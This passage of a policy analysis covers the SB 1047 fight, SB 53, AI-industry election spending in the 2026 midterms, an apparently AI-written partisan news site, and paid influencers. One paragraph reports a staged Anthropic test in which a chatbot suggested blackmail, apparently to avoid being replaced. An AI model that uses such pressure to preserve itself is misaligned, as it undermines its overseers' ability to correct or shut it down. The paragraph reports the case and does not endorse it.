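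### Four misrepresentations

Brookings identified four claims as the most significant misrepresentations of the bill. The table compares each claim with the bill's text at the time opponents were making the claim and with the text the legislature passed.

| Claim | Text at the time | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse a model | "Reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty" | "Reasonable care" |
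| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Yearly certification under penalty of perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement | Signed statement, with civil liability for lying |
| Open models must have a "kill switch" | Shutdown of "a covered model", and of copies and altered versions "controlled by a developer" | Shutdown only of what the developer controls |
| Start-ups, coders and academics are covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10²⁵ operations but no minimum cost | Minimum cost of $10 million for fine-tuning |

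R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned that the exemption would require developers to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024) reports that a16z's founders and their allies also wrote that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm. The bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" contradicted both claims. Yet a16z's chief legal officer quoted that definition correctly in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, and complained, more fairly, that the bill defined only what reasonable assurance was not (Andreessen Horowitz 2024). Brookings thinks the false claim probably helped to remove this stricter standard. The standard that replaced it has hundreds of years of court decisions behind it, so the amended bill was likely less demanding but more predictable.

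In June the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from founders claiming that the bill's perjury clause might put people who build AI in prison "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". In his reply of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Perjury requires an intentional lie, he wrote, so "good faith mistakes are not perjury". The claim was false, and a16z's lawyers conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law. But they argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about risk, and that a prosecutor might charge one who had left out an unlikely disaster. An ambitious prosecutor might have tried, but perjury cases are rare and hard to prove. The threat of perjury charges had therefore added little to the bill's force, while giving opponents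 a frightening argument. Legislators removed the threat in August.

**The kill switch.** Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, popularized the claim that a mandatory kill switch would "devastate" open-source development. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm the American AI ecosystem*, wrote on 6 August that nobody would build on a program that its maker could delete.

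Of the four claims, the claim that the shutdown duty covered downloaded copies of open models had the most basis in the bill's text. In early June the duty applied only to computers that the developer or a cluster operator controlled. The Assembly committee then tried to simplify the wording but made it ambiguous by attaching "controlled by a developer" to altered versions and copies and not to the original model. Wiener wrote that the amendment had made the exemption for open models "crystal clear", and a16z's lawyers correctly replied that it had not. On a careful reading, a downloaded copy was probably still exempt, because the bill listed unmodified copies among the versions that the duty covered only when the developer controlled them. Li ignored that limit. The August amendment added the missing words.

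Li also wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every use of their models. The bill would not have required them to unless they had spent $100 million on computing. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that larger public investment might lift them above it. a16z said that start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to train models, so the bill might have covered some companies that investors call start-ups. Lovely asked why a company that could afford such a model could not afford a safety plan.

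a16z also claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". It was right that the text set no minimum cost. But if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10²⁵ operations needed to qualify would cost about $30 million, which few small firms spend on adapting someone else's model. Prices for computing fall, so the firm had a reasonable case for a minimum in dollars, and the August amendment supplied one. Its further claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, was false. The duties fell on developers, and the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained or fine-tuned a model above the thresholds.

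Supporters also misdescribed the debate. Lovely accuses opponents of SB 1047 of bringing up extinction to distract from its contents, and the bill's sponsors told him they had much smaller catastrophes in mind. But the Assembly committee's own analysis opened with a quotation about human extinction and described the bill as a safeguard against it, so opponents did not have to invent the connection.

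### How the claims travelled

Opponents of SB 1047 organised against it through normal politics. The best evidence is Ng's letter thanking them after the veto. He credited Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, with organising "significant community efforts", Garry Tan with rallying Y Combinator, and Li and her Stanford institute with having "connected with politicians". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website a16z set up, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives.

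Lofgren sent her letter on 7 August, the day after Li's article appeared. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then publicly opposed it too. According to an article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, both the House members' letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li. Business groups in turn cited the politicians. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) quotes the House letter, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another of the eight. Counting the letters would therefore overestimate how many people had reached their opinion independently.

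The first step, that Li got the argument from investors, is an inference. Lovely writes that she was "parroting" a16z's talking points and reports that the firm had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up. *Fortune* did not mention the investment when it published her article, and it should have. But nobody has shown that a16z gave her the argument, and the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same objection to the shutdown rule in June.

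The link from a16z to Lofgren is also uncertain. Her letter cites neither Li nor a16z, but it cites a news article about Meta withholding a model from Europe that a16z had used five days earlier. She may have taken it from the firm's letter, or both may have read the news. Lovely also points to Lofgren's donations from technology companies and her daughter's job on Google's legal team. These are reasons for caution, but Lofgren was not simply repeating the industry's position, since she supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

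The claims changed as they spread. Lofgren repeated the kill switch argument but did not mention jail. None of the four misrepresentations appears in Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that federal work was meant "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same words Lofgren had used to Wiener. His staff may have borrowed them from her, or the phrase may have been in general use. The false claims had a clearer effect on the August amendments than on the governor's stated reasons, though they may also have frightened founders into lobbying him.

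### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He thought a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

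In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Astral Codex Ten went further and doubted that anybody wanted small models regulated. The veto message makes more sense as an argument that size is a poor guide to danger and that the law should regulate uses, which Ng and many others sincerely believed. But the message did not explain how such a law would prevent a biological attack. Wiener also said that Newsom's office raised none of these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, which makes it harder to believe that they were decisive.

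Supporters of S.B. 1047 prefer to attribute Newsom's veto to lobbying. Astral Codex Ten, relying partly on anonymous supporters of the bill, singles out Ron Conway, a technology investor who gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and who apparently lobbied against the bill. Nobody has documented that Newsom was returning a favour. Some critics of the bill also had much less money at stake. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the open-source developer Mozilla among the critics, along with Google.

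Party politics probably made the veto easier. With Pelosi and eight House Democrats against the bill, Newsom could reject something a Democratic legislature had passed without appearing to side with industry against his party. Politico reported that Pelosi had a more personal motive, because Wiener might run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Even if Politico was right, her motive would not explain Newsom's decision.

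Newsom most likely vetoed the bill because he shared some of the doubts about it and saw little political risk in a veto, while signing it would have angered donors and party leaders. We can't tell from the public record which of these mattered most. Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose neutral wording both sides had agreed on after opponents published one with loaded wording, so public opinion doesn't explain the veto. Nor does general hostility to AI laws, since Brice counts 17 other AI bills that Newsom had signed in the preceding weeks.

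### What survived in S.B. 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise on rules for frontier models. Wiener drew on their recommendations for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | S.B. 1047, as passed | S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing | 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
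| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Shutdown ability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |

Whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the two parts that Lofgren had liked, also survived. After the veto, Dean Ball had suggested breaking S.B. 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and expected that opponents and supporters could agree on some of them. S.B. 53 largely did this. Opponents also had little chance to repeat the four misrepresentations, because S.B. 53 had no assurance standard, perjury clause or kill switch, and its revenue threshold plainly excluded small start-ups from the main duties.

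Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored S.B. 1047, also sponsored S.B. 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI told Newsom that companies should have to meet only federal standards, and a16z suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states, an argument it had already used in 2024. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a 2025 interview, reports both objections and suggests that S.B. 53 was more popular because it was less severe. Its introduction still exaggerates S.B. 1047, describing it as making companies liable for "any harms" from their models.

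Newsom signed S.B. 53 despite these objections, so industry lobbying can't be the whole explanation for the 2024 veto. But the two decisions aren't fully comparable, because companies had much less to lose from a duty to publish plans than from a ban on risky releases. Newsom also had his own experts' advice to support him the second time. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, which made it harder to argue that California should wait for the federal government to act.

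The milder law left out several powers that officials later wanted, including the emergency shutdown order that Newsom himself was recommending by late 2026.

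## Election spending and hidden media in 2025 and 2026

Some of the investors who fought S.B. 1047 in 2024 helped to launch Leading the Future, an election spending group, in August 2025. In a press release quoted by Fortune (2025), its organisers promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A rival group, Public First, followed within months.

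### How Leading the Future works

Two political consultants run the network. Zac Moffatt heads Targeted Victory, which works for Republicans, and Josh Vlasto was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, according to the launch announcement in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). By the eve of the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, a16z and its two founders had given the network $125 million, according to Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings examined in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

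Of the roughly $52 million Leading the Future had paid out, $40 million went to two other committees: $20 million to Think Big, which campaigns among Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which campaigns among Republicans. The same donors can therefore pay for contradictory advertisements. In advertisements that don't mention AI, Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", meaning Trump's movement, while American Mission promoted the Texas Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

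It can also be hard to find out who receives the money. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that the two committees had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum 2026, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*). The allegation concerns the recipients, as the main donors are on the public record.

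The model for this spending is Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, and Andreessen and Horowitz are among its biggest donors. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and attacking a few critics as a warning to others. They spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California, and $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake's candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000.

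Fairshake's advertisements addressed whatever voters in a district cared about, which was seldom cryptocurrency. Other politicians still knew the industry had paid for them, and that was enough to make its point. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, told Bloomberg that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

Leading the Future has another reason to avoid mentioning AI in its advertisements. In a Pew survey, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, so an advertisement praising light rules could easily lose votes for its candidate. The network doesn't ask candidates to reject regulation in public, either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the network had endorsed three Democrats who all said AI needed regulation. It wants the rules to be federal,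 so a candidate can accept its help and still promise voters that Congress will regulate AI.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs advertisements about legislation instead of candidates and doesn't have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The nonprofit has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or about a dollar a name. Most of these people are probably real, but some may not have known what they were joining. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which could appeal to someone who wants much stricter rules than the group does.

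### Public First and Anthropic's money

Public First also divides its work by party. In the filings Koltai examined, its nonprofit, Public First Action, had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC for Democratic candidates, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, one for Republicans. These committees also praised or criticised Trump depending on the voters they were addressing, and the examples Koltai gives from Texas don't mention AI. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Public First with the Republican Chris Stewart, calls Leading the Future "the forcing function" for the group's creation.

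The public knows less about Public First's donors than about Leading the Future's, because most of Public First's money goes through a nonprofit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported at the end of June that Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million the group says it has raised. Public First Action does not have to name the donors of the other $60 million. People who criticise Build American AI as "dark money" should apply the same term to Public First Action.

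Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action in February without mentioning any limits on its use, and news outlets assumed it would pay for campaign ads. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had barred the group from spending the money on federal elections. The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, thought the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First by making it look like a match for its rival. When Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million in July, it stated the restriction openly.

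The restriction may matter less than it seems. Tax rules bar a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay under half of its spending. If Anthropic's $40 million all goes to public education, other donors can put nearly $40 million into campaigns without breaking the limit. It is also not always clear whether an advertisement is education or campaigning. Public First Action ran one that said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call him about AI safeguards. That may count as education, because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

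### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its example. Bores, a state assembly member, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary effectively decides the winner. Think Big's advertisements focused on his earlier job at Palantir, a contractor for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder who supports Trump's border crackdown, was a donor to Leading the Future. The advertisements were right about his job, but their charge of hypocrisy is misleading if his account of why he left is true.

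Micah Lasher won the primary on 23 June by about 39% to 35%. Published totals for AI money in the race range from under $6 million to over $27 million because they count different things. The lowest comes from a tracker by the advocacy group Demand Progress, which Common Dreams covered before the vote in *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two big networks, while Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* also includes smaller committees, including one funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen.

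| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $5.7 million | Common Dreams | Leading the Future against Bores, before the vote |
| More than $8 million | Transformer | Leading the Future against Bores, whole race |
| $15 million | NDTV Profit | Public First for Bores |
| More than $19 million | Transformer | All AI-linked super PACs for Bores |
| $21.3 million | Sledge | Both networks, for and against Bores |
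| More than $27 million | Transformer | All AI-linked super PACs, for and against Bores |

The AI money supporting Bores was more than twice the AI money opposing him, but Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. Adding his money to Leading the Future's gives about $18 million against Bores and $19 million for him, before counting what the candidates' own campaigns spent. These totals are too close to show what either side's spending achieved, so they don't support the claim that the industry bought the result or that the safety groups wasted their money.

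Lasher also started with large advantages. Jerry Nadler, his mentor, who was giving up the seat, endorsed him, as did Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance and Lasher 61%. On the eve of the vote it gave them 31% and 68%. Bores was nine points behind in an April poll and no more than four behind in the May polls, some of which had him ahead. His position improved while Leading the Future was attacking him, perhaps because the attacks made him nationally known, though he might have risen further without them. A four-point margin is small enough that $8 million of advertising could have mattered, but there is no way to test whether it did.

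The victory caused some problems for Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the network in October. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's spending.

### The midterm results

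The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, by Sledge's count for The Intercept. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by 29 October, five days before the vote. Leading the Future could have spent more, since it had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Another explanation is that the primary is the real contest in a safe district, and an outside group's help does more there than in November for a newcomer who needs name recognition.

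Leading the Future spent at least $54 million over the whole cycle, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The $63 million is far more than the roughly $24 million that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs in the filings Koltai examined, probably because it includes issue advertising.

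These records are weak evidence of influence. As an invented example, suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight in evenly matched races. It should expect 38 + 4 = 42 winners even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future also backed many candidates in safe seats, and its 41 winners are about what such a group could expect.

Public First's results also fit the national swing, in which Democrats did well almost everywhere. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the Democrats it backed did better than the Republicans. Its winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who championed Colorado's AI law. Both will bring expertise to the House, whether or not the money helped them win. Public First's best claim to have changed a result may be the primary that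 Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina narrowly won with more than $1.6 million of its help.

Some candidates backed by the industry lost in places where they should have won easily. American Mission and a new committee with close ties to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost, as did Aaron Flint, a Republican in a Montana district that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* had described as reliably Republican. Sherrod Brown, the best-known candidate Fairshake had helped defeat, won back a Senate seat partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres.

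Winning candidates do not always support their donors' agenda. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, now calls for "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stresses "American innovation and competitiveness", which is closer to the group's position, but he may already have held that view. Both networks look for candidates who agree with them, so researchers would have to compare these members' votes with those of similar members who got nothing to find out whether the money had an effect.

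The industry does have one advantage that election results don't reflect. Because of the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto, a group needs far fewer allies to block legislation than to pass it.

### The Wire by Acutus

While the super PACs avoided the subject of AI in their advertisements, an obscure news site called The Wire by Acutus was attacking the industry's critics by name. In spring 2026, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, got an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for the site and requested an interview, but only in writing. Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, concluded that Chen was almost certainly software.

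The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them through an AI detector, which classed 69% as entirely machine-written, 28% as partly so and three articles as human-written. The site's public code is stronger evidence, since detectors can be wrong. It includes a "Generate Story Draft" button and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway. At least one person, a Harvard Business School professor, appears to have given an interview believing he was talking to independent journalists.

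About 15% of the articles were about AI. They criticised Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed activists' rhetoric for violence against OpenAI. One article named the business clients of John Sherman, an AI safety campaigner, and said the site had asked each of them whether it would keep working with him. An article like this could damage someone's livelihood even if few people read it.

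Johnston's headline is a bold claim about who pays for the site, but his evidence for it is much thinner than his evidence about how the site works. Most of the evidence about funding involves Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Software writes most of the site | Detector results and the site's own code | Documented |
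| Hynes has promoted the site | He wrote or reposted two of only four posts on X linking to it | Documented |
| Novus works for Targeted Victory | Novus's published client list | Documented |
| Targeted Victory has a tie to Leading the Future | Its chief executive co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
| Novus runs the site | Articles that favour Novus's clients, and one that quotes Hynes | Circumstantial |
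| Leading the Future pays for the site | Similar arguments about AI, plus the ties above | Circumstantial |

The circumstantial claims could well be true, but no payment from the super PAC has come to light, and Johnston writes only that it "appears" to be funding the site. The site also ran articles favourable to drug makers, cryptocurrency firms and Republican Senate candidates, so a public relations firm could have set it up for its clients in general. Calling the site OpenAI's work goes even further beyond the evidence. OpenAI has denied any corporate tie to Leading the Future, though Brockman is the super PAC's largest individual backer and Johnston says an OpenAI executive guided its creation.

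Johnston is not neutral, since he believes the same network used an anonymous account to attack him. A reader complained under his article that Model Republic, which published it, did not explain who wrote for or funded the site. The complaint is reasonable, given that the article exposes hidden authorship, but it doesn't weaken the evidence in the code, which any visitor could inspect.

### Paid influencers on both sides

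Build American AI also paid social media influencers. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, WIRED found that lifestyle creators had praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity, and that marketing agencies had then recruited creators to warn about China. Creators were offered up to $5,000 for one TikTok video. A suggested script had the creator say they had "just learned" how hard China was trying to overtake the United States, and that China might get their children's data.

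*Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a report by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, partly confirmed WIRED's account. One of the creators, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, had labelled a post on 1 April as an advertisement without naming the advertiser. The report found that someone had since edited the post to name Build American AI as a partner. The group's payment for the pro-American posts is therefore well supported, but the details of the China offers rest on accounts from a marketing agency employee and creators who received the offers.

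In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described what looks like a larger operation. More than 80 influencers on X had posted links that passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for clicks. Most of the posts disclosed no payment. One was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, and other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, who had accused Humans First of astroturfing. The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend organised the posts, but they don't identify its clients. A single sponsor is unlikely to have been behind all the campaigns, because some attacked OpenAI as "woke" and three promoted articles that urged caution about AI.

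AI safety groups also pay creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires creators to devote 60% of their output during it to AI's effects on society, which can mean jobs as well as catastrophe.

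Payment alone is no worse on one side than the other. It matters more whether viewers can tell who paid and whether creators are expressing their own opinions. Build American AI's campaign does badly on both counts, because the edited post did not originally name the sponsor and the script presented a paid message as something the creator had just discovered. ControlAI was named on at least some of its sponsorships. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, which suggests that ControlAI did not dictate his opinions. The Frame Fellowship controls the subject of most of a creator's work but not the conclusion. That is still influence, and its fellows' audiences deserve to know about it.

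The safety side also has problems with accuracy. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos, told the Berkeley fellows about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. The detail was real, but a viewer who saw only the title would have little idea that it came from a staged test.

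### The effect on the standing of AI risk policy

Opponents' election spending probably didn't lower the public standing of AI risk policy, because so much of it never mentioned the subject. Americans became warier of AI during the campaign. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll. That year's fights over data centres and AI-enabled hacking explain the change better than anything Public First did.

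The effect on politicians is harder to judge, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill because of what happened to Bores leaves no record. Still, the members of Congress who put forward strict frontier bills after the election were evidently not deterred. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, admitted that "beat China", one of the industry's favourite arguments, had not resonated where it needed to.

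Acutus is unlikely to have changed many minds, since only four posts on X had linked to it. Its exposure probably hurt the industry more than its articles had hurt critics, because it gave supporters of regulation a vivid example of AI being used to deceive people for political ends. The influencer campaigns reached far more people, but their effect on opinion is unknown.

Supporters of AI risk policy gained attention from the Bores race, but they also came to look more like the allies of one company. Transformer points out that Public First Action described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Most of the $19 million behind Bores came from a network that people associated with Anthropic, which made it easier to present a dispute over safety law as a feud between two AI firms. Lasher presented it that way in his victory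 speech, saying he had news for "the two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat and promising not to take direction from either.

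## How the framing of AI shapes what policies contain

In his victory speech, Micah Lasher talked about two AI companies' interest in a seat in Congress, not about AI safety law. Listeners who see the issue that way would probably turn to campaign finance rules for a remedy and have little reason to discuss audits or incident reports. Frames can affect legislation in the same way, by changing the problem that legislators think they are solving.

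### From a frame to a law

How a legislator frames the problem makes some policy tools look suitable and others irrelevant. The choice of tool then largely determines which committee hears the bill, which agency enforces it and which interest groups take part. Those groups also press for their own changes.

If legislators think of an AI model that can find security holes in software as a defective product, they will consider liability, and lawyers and insurers will come to the hearings. If they think of it as a weapon, they will consider government testing, and security officials may settle much of the policy in private. If they think of it as a new industry, universities and start-ups will ask for research money. Recent laws and bills assign AI oversight to very different agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, while the three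 federal bills of late 2026 would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. New York has put its frontier AI office in the department that supervises banks and insurers.

The table shows what each main frame tends to favour. The rows on growth, China and ethics draw on Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), and the row on jobs draws on Chueri and Törnberg.

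| Frame | Measures it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Research funding, training, partnerships between universities and firms | American AI Initiative |
| Rivalry with China | Public investment, export controls, military use | US Innovation and Competition Act |
| Ethics and rights | Transparency, tests for bias, precaution | Colorado's 2021 law on insurance pricing |
| Security | Tests for weapons and hacking skills, incident reports | California's S.B. 53 |
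| Jobs | Support for adoption, retraining, limits on use at work, income support | Free AI training for British workers |
| Children | Limits on manipulative chatbots | New York's October 2026 chatbot law for minors |
| Data centres | Moratoria, zoning limits | Moratorium bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez |

These are only tendencies. McGuire fears a Chinese lead in AI as much as anyone and still wants safety testing before release.

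### What Congress picked up from the public

Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, measured how often Americans used the growth, competition and ethics frames from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, and sorted them by keyword. Growth was the most common frame. The share of Congress members' posts about AI that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, and the share that used the frame of competition with China rose from almost none to about a quarter.

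Schiff then tested whether Congress followed the public. In weeks when public posting about AI was one standard deviation higher (a typical swing), members of Congress posted 22% more about AI. The increase was 20% for posts that used the growth frame, 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero. Schiff concludes that policymakers may listen to the public only when people talk about the economic side of AI.

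The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Members of Congress posted about AI and growth only 2.3 times a week on average, so a 20% increase is less than half a post a week. The estimate for ethics is not much smaller, but it is less certain. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not representative of the public, and only about 5% of their posts touched on ethics. Schiff warns that outside events could have influenced both groups at once. In an earlier email experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) found that state legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic framings.

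Schiff also measured only attention. To find out whether frames change the contents of laws, researchers have to follow particular bills.

### Four triggers of partisan division

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) study state laws from 2019 to 2022 and survey legislators. They identify four things that can divide the parties over a new issue: how people define the problem, which tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue ends up in.

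The survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states answered. The parties agreed on general statements. About 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, including 70% of Republicans. The parties disagreed about tools, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. The partisan gap also varied by use. On police AI, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while the parties hardly differed on driverless cars.

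The survey's 2% response rate is low, and the people who answered were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Nobody from California or Texas took part. The case studies are more informative about how frames affect a law's text.

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When supporters talked about racial bias, opponents replied that the problem was theoretical. The Republican sponsor then argued that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept a public right to inspect the software's documents and passed the bill unanimously.

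In 2019, Illinois required employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported the law. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview. Although the amendment had no enforcement provisions, a group of Republicans voted against it.

In 2021, the Colorado legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups took opposite sides on it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, the legislature considered a pause on new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported the pause, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The pause passed with the votes of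 some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues call one of the strategies in these cases "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is an area such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own experts, lobbyists and long-running disputes. A new issue like AI could belong to several, so a bill's supporters can choose the one where it will meet the least resistance. In Colorado, supporters linked facial recognition to schools as well as policing. In Idaho, they made the bill part of a wider debate about government use of technology. A lawsuit helped them do this by challenging software the state had used for decisions about Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes.

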